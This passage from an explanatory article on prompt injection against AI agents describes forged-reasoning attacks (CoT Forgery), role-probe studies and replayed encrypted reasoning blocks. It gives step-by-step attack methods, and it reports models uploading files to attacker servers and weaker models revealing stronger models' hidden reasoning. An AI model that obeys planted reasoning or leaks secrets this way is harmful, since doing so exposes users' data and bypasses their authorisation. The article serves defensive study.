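| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with the output check | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 46 attempts on the original model, 170 on the trained one and 350 with the check. These figures are rough because some tasks were much easier to break than others and testers learned as they went. The training increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need, which may discourage someone who has to type each one, but less so someone who can test thousands automatically.

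The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished defender, which was no longer being trained. The attacker's success rate began low and kept climbing, though the output check slowed the climb. Kariyappa and Suh saw a similar difference on GPT-5.3, where their own checks reduced violations by 86% against fixed attacks but by only 45% against adaptive ones.

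OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A page can give a believable reason for sending a file without faking a system message or ordering the model to ignore earlier instructions. Training models to handle obvious conflicts between instructions helps less against such attacks.

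### Designs that don't depend on recognising roles

The application can limit the damage without help from the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user is allowed to do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and the use of passwords. For the railway assistant, this means a confirmation request before any upload, although people stop reading such requests if they appear too often.

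CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's to divide the work between two models, so that untrusted text can't choose what the system does. One model plans and never receives the web page. The other reads the page and has no tools. The railway request would go as follows:

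1. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has the reading model summarise it and shows the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the page as a value, with a label recording where it came from.
3. The reading model receives the page and returns a summary, which also carries the label.
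4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the inputs against security rules.

The hidden instruction reaches only the reading model. Even if that model follows it, it can't upload anything, because the program contains no upload command. The labels matter when a program contains a risky step. If the user asks the assistant to send the password file to the station's support address, the address has to come from the page. Its label records that source, so a rule can block the call or require the user's approval first.

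The design also makes it unnecessary to decide where reasoning ranks. The planning model's trace contains nothing from the page, so an outsider can't write text that the planner mistakes for its own reasoning. The reading model can still become confused, but the result is then a bad summary. CaMeL doesn't prevent a page from making the assistant report false train times.

On AgentDojo, the system completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, up from 67% for an earlier version. The same kind of agent without a defence completed 84%. The system also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Someone must also write the security rules, and rules that are too strict bring back frequent confirmation requests.

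The loss averages seven points but is larger for certain jobs, because the planner has to decide on its steps without reading what the tools return. This works for a summary, but when a user says "do what the email asks", the steps depend on what the email says. Debugging is also difficult, because each error message determines what to try next. Much of the usefulness of agents comes from such jobs, which require the model to read untrusted text, reason about it and choose its next tool call within the same sequence.

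## Text that imitates the model's own reasoning

When an agent reads untrusted text and reasons about it in the same sequence, an attacker can imitate both the user and the model. In the railway example, the hidden part of the page would contain the command to upload the password file, followed by a short paragraph that imitates the assistant's notes and concludes that the upload is allowed. The role marker still labels the whole page as tool output. The fake notes contain no markers for a secure tokenizer to split.

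Ye and colleagues call this attack CoT Forgery and attribute it to role confusion. In their explanation, the model infers where text comes from largely from how it sounds, so it trusts text that sounds like reasoning as if it were its own. They tested both the attack and the explanation, and the evidence that the attack works is stronger than the evidence for the explanation.

### Two experiments with forged reasoning

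Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the forgeries. Given a harmful request and samples of the target model's reasoning, it produced a passage that cites an invented rule and concludes that the request is permissible. Some targets hide their reasoning traces, so the researchers got those models to reason in the visible answer and collected samples there. They tried each forgery once, without revising it and without access to the target's weights.

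In the first experiment, the forged reasoning was part of the user's message. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests for testing safety training. Without the forgeries, six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4% of them. With the forgeries, the attack success rate averaged about 60% across the six models. It was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three sizes of GPT-5. For three Chinese models, the rate was 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

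Gemini also judged the answers, and counted an attack as successful only if the model provided the harmful information. Using the same model to write the forgeries and judge the results is a weakness, but lenient judging would not easily explain an increase from almost nothing to 60%.

The railway example comes from the second experiment, where the plain upload command rarely worked except on gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers added a paragraph of forged reasoning to the command on each page, the attack succeeded 56 to 70% of the time across all the models. An attempted upload counted as a success even if it failed.

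In one published transcript, the user had warned the model about malicious commands in the page. The model first noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets is not allowed, but then applied a made-up exception from the forged paragraph and sent the file.

### Bad arguments and plain prose

Forged reasoning adds both an argument and a style to a request, and either could make the model comply. Ye and colleagues separated the two effects by changing one at a time.

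The first test used absurd arguments in the forged passages. For example, the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. A model that treated the passages as someone else's claims should reject absurd arguments more often than plausible ones. But the absurd forgeries succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

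This result alone doesn't show that the model took the passage for its own reasoning, because the model might obey anything that looks like a rule. To check this, the second test used an auxiliary model to rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the invented rule and the argument but removing the clipped phrasing typical of the target's traces. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell sharply on every model. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on how the passage was worded rather than on the rule.

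The rewriting changed several features at once, including sentence structure, vocabulary and pronouns. It may also have made the passage less forceful or less like an official policy. The test therefore identifies style as the cause only in a broad sense, and it doesn't show what the style does inside the model.

### How a role probe works

To find out, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate from a model's internal state which role it assigns to each token. They built them as follows:

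1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the markers of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the hidden state of every token in the passages. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer of the model.
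4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the hidden state.

If hₜ is the hidden state of token t, the classifier gives each role r a score wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ, where the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ are learned in training. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles s. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's CoTness:

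CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the probabilities for the other roles.

The design depends on the copies being identical. In real conversations, user text has user markers and also tends to look like a question, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn to recognise questions. Here the words are the same in every role, so the classifier can only use the effect of the markers. The researchers also added random filler text so that a token's position would not reveal its role.

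### Three ways to label one conversation

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b answers a beginner's questions about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. So the probes worked on real dialogue, even though they had not been trained on any.

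Next, the researchers deleted all the markers. The CoTness of the reasoning was still 83%, even though the probe had been trained only on the effect of markers. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside a single user message. The reasoning was now marked as user text, but its CoTness was 85% and its Userness only 2%. In this model, writing that sounds like reasoning produces the same internal signal as the reasoning marker, even when it is marked as user text.

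A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. It put text written by users inside tool markers, as happens when a web page contains a command that sounds like the user's.

| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
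| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Wording has a larger effect than the markers. The markers have some effect, since Toolness rises in all four models, but if they determined the role, the third column would be close to zero and the last close to 100%.

This larger test covered user and assistant text, not reasoning. In their essay, Ye and colleagues write that every model they tested clearly separates user text from assistant text, but that fewer separate reasoning as clearly. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good at separating reasoning. The tomato conversation may therefore show the effect for reasoning at its clearest.

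For system messages, position matters more than markers. The researchers removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message at token 100. Its Systemness was about 5%, while that of unmarked text at the beginning was close to 100%. This fits what Wang, Jiang and colleagues found earlier, that models give special weight to whatever comes first. In a test of 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted moderately well which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow.

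Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known fault in which Claude's answer includes something that sounds like a user's command, and Claude then treats it as a real instruction on later turns. An agent with this fault could supply its own approval for an action that needs a person's consent.

### Higher readings, more successful attacks

If role confusion explains the attacks, forgeries with higher CoTness should succeed more often. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages from the first experiment had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because the forger exaggerated the typical features of a trace. Rewriting the passages in ordinary prose lowered their CoTness to 29%, and their Userness was then 63%.

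The researchers sorted all 626 attempts, half in each style, into groups by the CoTness of the forged text. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The probe uses only the input, so CoTness can be used to predict how likely an attempt is to succeed before the model writes anything.

They also removed individual features of the reasoning style, one at a time.

| What the rewriting changed | CoTness | Attack success rate |
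|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical two-word phrase, "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Everything | 20% | 10% |

The two measures fall in nearly the same order, which supports the explanation. The size of each step is less certain because the paper attributes the results to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates equal the averages for all six models. In the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b's rate was above 80%.

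A separate test on gpt-oss-20b used ordinary injections with no forged reasoning. The researchers placed the same upload command in 212 different templates. Some attributed the command to the user or a tool in plain words, some imitated the markers of other models, and some gave no indication of a role. The researchers then measured the Userness of the command alone. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest.

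Naming the user might make an attack more successful for some reason other than raising Userness, so the researchers fitted a regression that also accounted for the role each template declared. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. In this model, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

Ye and colleagues speculate that if role confusion is a matter of degree, text could influence a model without containing any command. For example, an enthusiastic product page might make a shopping agent more enthusiastic and so more likely to buy. In their early tests, web text could change an agent's trust or scepticism, but mentioning cockroaches on a food product's page did not reduce purchases.

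### Whether the confusion causes the compliance

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), questions the paper's causal claim by comparing CoTness to a thermometer reading, which predicts who is ill even though cooling the thermometer cures nobody. The style of a forgery might affect the model through some other route and raise CoTness as a by-product. Every correlation in the paper would then look the same as if CoTness were the cause.

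Mogford rebuilt the experiments with gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card, and the main results were in the same direction. Mogford then tested the cause directly by changing the model's internal state without changing the text, using 16 harmful questions in both styles.

The first method, steering, pushes the hidden states in the direction the probe associates with reasoning. This changed the CoTness reading as intended but hardly changed the model's behaviour. With CoTness set to about 93% in both cases, the plain forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and the styled ones 75%. However, steering was too weak for this result to show whether CoTness was only a by-product. Mogford ran a control using a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change the outcome if steering works at all, and it barely did.

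The second method, patching, replaces the hidden states of a styled forgery with those of its plain version. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. Mogford concluded that neither method could settle the question.

Two of Mogford's other observations favour the by-product explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and plain forgeries lies outside the directions that the probe uses, and among forgeries of the same style, CoTness no longer predicts which ones succeed. Both observations come from only 16 questions and one model, so they are only suggestive.

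Charles Ye, the paper's first author, who comments as charlescye, agreed that the probes measure a consequence of the model's internal role signal rather than the signal itself. The team's early steering experiments had also failed to hold up. Ye's causal argument rests on the 212 templates. It uses a method from economics called instrumental variables, which relies on something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Here the template changes the perceived role while the command stays the same. Compliance can't cause the Userness reading, because the reading comes first. A hidden third factor would have to respond to both real role markers and false declarations of a role, and also influence compliance. Ye argues that anything with these properties is role perception or part of it. Ye accepts that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because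 rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

The argument depends on templates affecting compliance only through the role the model perceives. One of the templates with the lowest Userness puts the command inside the arguments of a tool call, and the model may ignore it there because it looks like quoted data, whoever it seems to come from. Ye could reply that distinguishing instructions from quoted data is part of perceiving a role, so the disagreement is partly about what "role" covers. The disagreement matters to a developer mainly when choosing a remedy. Reasoning style and false declarations help attackers under either explanation, but correcting what the probe measures would stop the attacks only if the probe measures their cause.

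Edelman and colleagues provide some independent support. They asked two open models to identify who had written each part of a conversation. The models wrongly attributed part of a tool message to someone else exactly when that part was an injection that had fooled them. This evidence is also correlational, and it concerns injections that impersonate users, but it doesn't depend on a linear probe.

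### Structure can mislead a model too

Ye and colleagues present wording as the dominant cue, but Edelman and colleagues find that models differ. They showed each model a conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether those words came from a tool result. One version had misleading wording but no fake boundaries. The other put random web text between fake boundaries, so the wording gave no clue. Fake boundaries fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading wording almost never did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording than with fake boundaries.

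A model could identify the speaker by any of three rules, and on ordinary conversations all of them give the right answer.

| Rule | Imitated wording | Fake boundary | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the wording | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Use the last thing that looks like a marker | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Use the last real special token | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Training against one kind of attack may therefore move a model from the first rule to the second. This happened to a very small model that the researchers trained from scratch. It first relied on wording, and after training against imitated wording it resisted that attack but accepted fake boundaries. Attacks that combined imitated wording with fake boundaries worked throughout. Similarly, training Qwen3.5-27B against imitated wording barely helped it against fake boundaries, and training it against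 fake boundaries did not help it against imitated wording.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) adds evidence from open models given conflicting instructions. For an instruction that came first, a plain-text label naming its sender had more effect than its real message role in 24 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode.

A model that has learned to ignore forged text in the style of its own reasoning may therefore still accept the same passage inside a fake reasoning marker. ChatInject combined style and marker in a simple way, by putting short expressions of agreement inside reasoning markers.

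### How far the results reach

Ye and colleagues used probes on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The link between CoTness and successful forgeries comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, and so do the 1,000 agent attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-5's hidden states, so the explanation for its failures is extrapolated from smaller models.

The probes also assume that a role corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. If a model represents roles in a more complicated way, a linear classifier would miss part of the signal. The researchers reply that real markers, imitated style and plain declarations all produce the same reading, and that this reading predicts the model's behaviour. This shows that the probes measure something relevant, though they may not measure all of it.

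OpenAI has since replaced the closed models in the study. According to the essay, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning by June 2026, though it gives no figures. The researchers think these models have learned to detect text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, rather than to check its role. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 still followed fake user messages in tool output almost as often as real ones. A model that reliably read the role markers would not do this.

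### Other attacks with planted reasoning

Earlier attacks had also exploited models' reasoning. H-CoT (Kuo et al., 2025) used the intermediate reasoning displayed by models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to get past their safety checks. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) automates the search for harmful reasoning prompts by repeatedly varying and selecting them, and reports better overall results than H-CoT. Both attacks put their text in the user's message.

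*AdversarialCoT* (2026) is closer to the railway page. The attacker plants one document in a collection that the model searches. An attacking agent questions the target model to learn its reasoning style and which evidence it relies on, and keeps revising the document until the false reasoning in it misleads the model. The paper does not show how much of the effect comes from getting the document retrieved and how much from the imitated reasoning.

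These attacks show that the problem of planted reasoning isn't limited to one paper's method. But without a comparison like the rewriting test, a successful attack doesn't show whether the model mistook the text for its own reasoning or was merely persuaded by it.

### The cost of suspicion

Ye and colleagues object to the remedy of training models to be suspicious of text that sounds like reasoning. They argue that a model that can't reliably identify the source of such text will distrust its own reasoning as well as forgeries.

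They expect three problems. Attackers can keep adjusting a forgery until it no longer looks suspicious. The model has to use some of its capacity to check whether its thoughts are genuine. And people can no longer rely on the trace to explain why the model acted, because the model may have disregarded it. The last problem matters most for safety, since developers hope to find dangerous plans by reading traces.

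The same problem arises with user instructions. A model that resists injections by treating all uploads as suspicious will also be less likely to comply when the real user asks for one. Whether the upload happens then depends on the model's judgement of what is acceptable rather than on what the user authorised.

Charles Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks has already had this effect. Ye reports that models that resist injections better also seem to notice more readily when someone has altered their earlier output, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

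Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied that ability to notice alterations more systematically. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted reasoning for the opposite answer into the model's own turn. Because outsiders can't write in Claude Opus 4.5's thinking channel, they put the reasoning for that model in an imitation thinking block in the visible response.

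When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 35.2% of the planted passages and never mistook its own text for planted text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text, was therefore 67.6%. With more explicit prompting, it identified 95% of the planted passages.

The results on longer coding tasks are closer to what Ye and colleagues fear. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written almost all the earlier assistant turns, including most of its own successful ones. This shows that suspicion can spread to genuine output, though the experiment didn't measure whether the model relied any less on the turns it denied writing.

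Models also relied on insecure cues to detect imitations. They flagged passages as foreign mainly because the style didn't match, so a better imitation should escape notice more often. In some transcripts, software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text wasn't its own.

### Defences that don't require distrust

A model could judge its reasoning by its content without working out who wrote it. The rule about the green shirt is a bad reason to give dangerous instructions even if the model came up with it, and the model's own reasoning also contains mistakes. In the preference experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original answer in 48.6% of cases with planted reasoning. In about 25% of cases it did so without identifying the passage as foreign, so a model can resist planted reasoning without detecting it.

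This addresses the concern about wasted effort better than the concern about readable traces. If a model returns to its original answer without explanation, it acts against the reasoning in its trace, and someone reading that trace would predict the wrong action. The trace would be less misleading if the model wrote down why it changed its mind.

Another approach checks for role confusion from outside the model, without changing what the model trusts. The server knows the true role of every token, so it can compare that role with a probe's reading and raise an alarm when they differ. Ye and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Edelman and colleagues tested it with probes trained to tell tool output from everything else. The probes worked best when the training conversations consisted of random tokens, and these probes separated clean conversations from successful impersonations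 almost perfectly. At false alarm rates below 1%, they did better than probes trained on real injections.

Asking the model itself who wrote a passage was less secure, because the attacker could include an instruction to attribute everything to the tool. With that instruction, Gemma 4 31B missed nearly all the injections and Qwen3.5-27B missed about three quarters.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, tested role probes on a wider range of injections and got weaker results. They tried 2,000 attacks on each of two open models. Their version of the probe measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message. They compared it with Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and PIShield, a classifier trained to recognise prompts containing injections.

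Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
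| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Role probes and Attention Tracker were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, while PIShield was better at detecting those that failed. An obvious injection is easy to recognise, and the model may resist it for the same reason. A detector that mainly catches failed attacks can score well in a test and still miss the ones that succeed.

These scores are probably lower than the nearly perfect ones because the attacks differed. Edelman and colleagues tested only impersonation, while Gupta and Tembey included injections that don't imitate another role, which a role probe can't be expected to catch. Neither group tested probes on forged reasoning in a web page. A probe that separates tool output from everything else should in principle detect it, because it would classify the forged passage as something other than tool output.

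Mogford's question matters in practice because, if CoTness or Userness is only a by-product of a successful attack, an attacker could search for wording that controls the model without raising the probe's reading. If it reflects the cause of the attack's success, evading the probe should also weaken the attack. Probes also require access to hidden states, so providers and people who run open models can use them, but customers of a hosted service can't.

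Another defence is to check claims against a record of events. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies agents that save their reasoning and read it again later, which lets an attacker plant forged entries. An earlier defence, SENTINEL, reduced the success rate of basic forgeries from 100% to 0% but gave almost no protection against reworded ones. Those succeeded 98 to 100% of the time on GPT models and 44% on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so greater ability didn't protect the model. The new defence checks what the agent did instead of relying on the model's judgement, and it reduced the success rate of both kinds of forgery to 0% on all three models tested.

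For the railway assistant, the software could use such a record to disprove a forged note claiming that the user had already approved the upload, because no approval took place. The record wouldn't help against an invented rule that uploads are allowed during a backup, since a rule isn't an event that the software can look up.

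## Genuine reasoning replayed in the wrong conversation

An attacker doesn't need to imitate a model's reasoning if the provider accepts real reasoning from another conversation. In May 2026, Matthew Green, the cryptographer who tested the timing leak, reported in Cryptography Engineering that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected encrypted reasoning blocks he had altered. They accepted unaltered blocks in a different session, even on a different account. OpenAI also let him move blocks between models, while Anthropic was stricter about this.

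The lack of an error shows that the server could decrypt the block, but not that the model used it. Green usually saw no effect on the answer. In one case, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and when Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, the model produced the same number unprompted. Attempts to extract secrets this way mostly failed. If Green had told the model not to reveal the data, it generally followed that instruction in the new session too.

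Green inferred that each provider probably encrypts everyone's reasoning with a single key. This matters to customers who forbid the provider from keeping their data, because whoever holds that key can read the blocks those customers store themselves. Green also warned developers of chat applications that a malicious user who can insert structured data into the conversation could add a reasoning block from elsewhere.

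Green reported the replays together with the timing leak, and neither company treated them as urgent. Green couldn't name a specific harm either, but advised both companies to make blocks unusable outside their own session and account.

OpenAI apparently already had an account check in some set-ups. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault that affected users of LiteLLM, software that spreads requests over several model deployments. In February 2026, follow-up requests failed when LiteLLM sent them to a deployment under a different organisation, and users got an error message about a mismatched organisation ID in the encrypted content. Green's successful replays three months later suggest that this check didn't cover every account or every block.

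### Three kinds of compatibility

Panfilov and colleagues extended Green's work in an August 2026 paper. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and distinguished three ways a block could work outside its original setting.

| Compatibility | What the server accepts | Legitimate use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across sessions | A block in a different order or in another conversation | Shortening or editing a long history | Putting real reasoning into an invented conversation |
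| Across users | A block from another person's account | Continuing a shared session | Reading someone's private data, or planting reasoning in their session |
| Across models | A block from another model by the same provider | Changing models partway through a job | Getting a weaker model to reveal a stronger model's reasoning |

The Gemini models tested could all use each other's reasoning blocks. Claude models could do the same, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all earlier OpenAI generations, but the older OpenAI models tested accepted only their own.

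### How a weaker model revealed a stronger one's reasoning

A model receives its earlier reasoning as readable text, so providers train their strongest models to refuse requests to repeat it and may also filter the output. Smaller models, built for speed and low cost, often lack these protections.

An attacker could therefore take a block from Claude Opus 4.8, send it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and get Haiku to copy the reasoning into its answer. The attacker didn't need to break the encryption or persuade Opus to disclose anything. Panfilov and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to decode reasoning from Claude models, GPT-5.6 Luna for OpenAI's models and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for Google's. A single fixed request worked on Haiku, while Luna needed different requests for different blocks and several attempts. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku would cost about $720.

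To check the copies, they collected reasoning on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. They compared the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported with the length of the recovered text, measured with the same model's tokenizer. For every model tested, the two numbers were close on most problems. The reported counts are probably accurate, since providers charge by them. However, a paraphrase of the right length would also pass this test.

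The researchers also looked for signs that other companies had trained their models on such traces. They gave Kimi K3, an openly available model, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on each of 30 difficult exam questions, and let it write the rest. On 29 of the questions, Kimi K3's visible answer shared more wording with Opus's answer than it did without the fragment. Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change. The similarity is unusual, but the researchers say it cannot establish that Kimi K3 learned from Claude's reasoning.

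### Secrets in published sessions

People publish agent sessions so that others can check or continue the work, and many of these files still contain encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, which contained 315,320 blocks. A language model found private information in 1,028 blocks (0.3%), but this affected 4.9% of sessions because the average session contained 47 blocks.

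The recovered text included 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal information. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people, because some agent tests include a fictional customer with a passport and a payment card. The credentials are more worrying because genuine users' sessions contained 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, as well as API keys and passwords.

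An attacker who decodes published sessions doesn't have to query the strong model, because someone else's queries have already produced the reasoning. A provider that looks for suspicious requests to its strongest model would see nothing unusual. The researchers expect private company archives to contain more secrets than published sessions, since people are usually careful about what they publish.

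### An instruction hidden in a shared session

A block can also carry an instruction into someone else's session. Long agent jobs are expensive, so a user may download another person's session and continue from where it stopped. Panfilov and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker gives a model an instruction, such as to copy certain files to an outside server, and the model accepts it in its reasoning.
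2. The attacker keeps the encrypted block and throws away the visible messages.
3. The attacker inserts the block into a session about something else and publishes the session.
4. A victim continues the session. The provider decrypts the block and places it among the model's earlier reasoning, where the model takes the instruction for its own decision.

For their first demonstration, the researchers told o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, to back up every PowerPoint file it worked on to an outside address, supposedly to protect the data. They then moved the resulting reasoning block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, where the visible request was for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server, although the request didn't mention backups.

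A careful user could have found the upload by reading the script before running it. In the second demonstration, the model was an agent and carried out the instruction itself. The researchers took a long session from PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can handle the later stages of training a language model. Haiku 4.5 wrote reasoning that accepted an instruction to record the research method in a text file and upload the file after each update. The researchers inserted this reasoning near the end of the session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session in Claude Code, it followed the instruction, uploading the file after every change.

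Both demonstrations are proofs of concept. The paper gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the attack would fail. It also doesn't compare the hidden instruction with the same instruction in readable text, so it doesn't measure how much the model's trust in its own reasoning matters. The instructions were fairly innocent, since backups and research notes are normal parts of a job. A model might resist a plan to upload a password file even if the plan appeared in its own reasoning.

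In each case, a weaker model wrote the reasoning and a stronger one acted on it. This probably makes the attack easier, because the weaker model's reasoning already ends in accepting the instruction and the stronger model only has to continue from that point.

Recognising message roles doesn't help against replayed reasoning. Forged reasoning on a web page is still inside a tool message, so a model that reliably read its role markers would identify the page as its source. But the provider's software puts a replayed block in the reasoning channel, and the block sounds like reasoning because a model wrote it. A role probe that checks for a mismatch between the marker and the model's internal state would find none.

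### Why a check of the visible conversation misses it

Suppose someone publishes a session in which the railway assistant planned a journey, and one of the session's encrypted blocks contains a decision to upload the password file the next time the assistant runs a command. A cautious user scans the session for prompt injections before continuing it. The scanner finds only material about trains in the messages, web pages and answers. Neither the scanner nor the user can read the encrypted block. There may be no reasoning summary to check either, since newer Claude models leave that field empty by default.

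The user's software can still block the upload command, but its cause is harder to find than with an ordinary injection. After an ordinary injection, an investigator can search the history for the web page that contained the instruction. Here the visible history contains no such instruction, so the upload seems to have originated with the model.

### Storing the reasoning or binding the block

If the provider kept all reasoning on its own server, the developer would have only a random identifier for each trace and no reasoning block to send to a weaker model. The provider would still have to check who is using the identifier, since otherwise an attacker could replay it instead of the block. Panfilov and colleagues note that keeping reasoning on the server requires more storage and makes the service more complicated.

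Customers who forbid data retention can't use server storage. OpenAI treats the storage setting as off for customers covered by the promise in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), even if a request turns it on.

Context binding leaves the block with the developer but makes it valid only in its original setting. The provider can add an account identifier to the protected part of the block and compare it with the account that sends the block back. This check adds little overhead, doesn't require the provider to store the conversation, and prevents strangers from decoding published blocks. It doesn't stop attackers from extracting reasoning that they generated on their own accounts.

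An account check can also interrupt honest work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool reached a usage limit, switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key that belonged to a different organisation, and could no longer continue the session. Copying the conversation into a new session lost much of the detail. To fix the LiteLLM fault, Kankute and colleagues had the software label each block with the deployment that produced it and send later requests back to that deployment. These requests bypass the usual limits on how many each deployment receives, because they would fail anywhere else.

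A faulty check can do the same damage. For several hours on 23 January 2026, some requests to Claude failed when a conversation moved between cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Anthropic advised customers not to mix platforms during the repair and warned that reasoning from that period might keep causing errors afterwards.

Limiting a block to the model that wrote it stops a weaker model from reading it, but users lose the earlier reasoning whenever they switch models. This also happens when the service switches models without the user choosing it, such as when it moves a conversation to a fallback model after a refusal.

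### How a hash rejects a moved block

A server can bind a block to the text before it by putting a hash of that text, a short number calculated from it, in the block's protected header. When the block comes back, the server hashes the text that precedes it in the current conversation and compares the two hashes.

A toy hash shows how this works. It starts at 5. For each message, it multiplies the current number by 31, adds the number of letters in the message and keeps the last three digits. The attacker's original conversation and the victim's have the same standing instructions but different requests.

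| Step | Original conversation | Victim's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: "Help the user" (11 letters) | 5 × 31 + 11 = 166 | 5 × 31 + 11 = 166 |
| User's request | "Back up every file" (15 letters) | "Summarise this page" (17 letters) |
| Hash before the reasoning block | 166 × 31 + 15 = 5,161, so 161 | 166 × 31 + 17 = 5,163, so 163 |

When the model produced the block, the server stored 161 in it. In the victim's conversation the server calculates 163, so it rejects the block. The attacker can't change the 161 to 163 without invalidating the authentication tag. In this toy version, another request with 15 letters would also give 161, but with a real cryptographic hash, finding two texts that give the same value is practically impossible.

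The hash covers only the text before the block, so the original user can add new messages after it. If the attacker copies the whole conversation to another account, the result is still 161. Starting the calculation with an account number prevents this. If the original account is 5 and the new one is 8, the copied conversation gives 44 instead of 161.

The disadvantage is that applications have legitimate reasons to change old text. They shorten long conversations, remove temporary reminders, change the list of tools or let users branch off from an earlier point. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose a looser chain:

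aₙ₊₁ = H(user ID ∥ session ID ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

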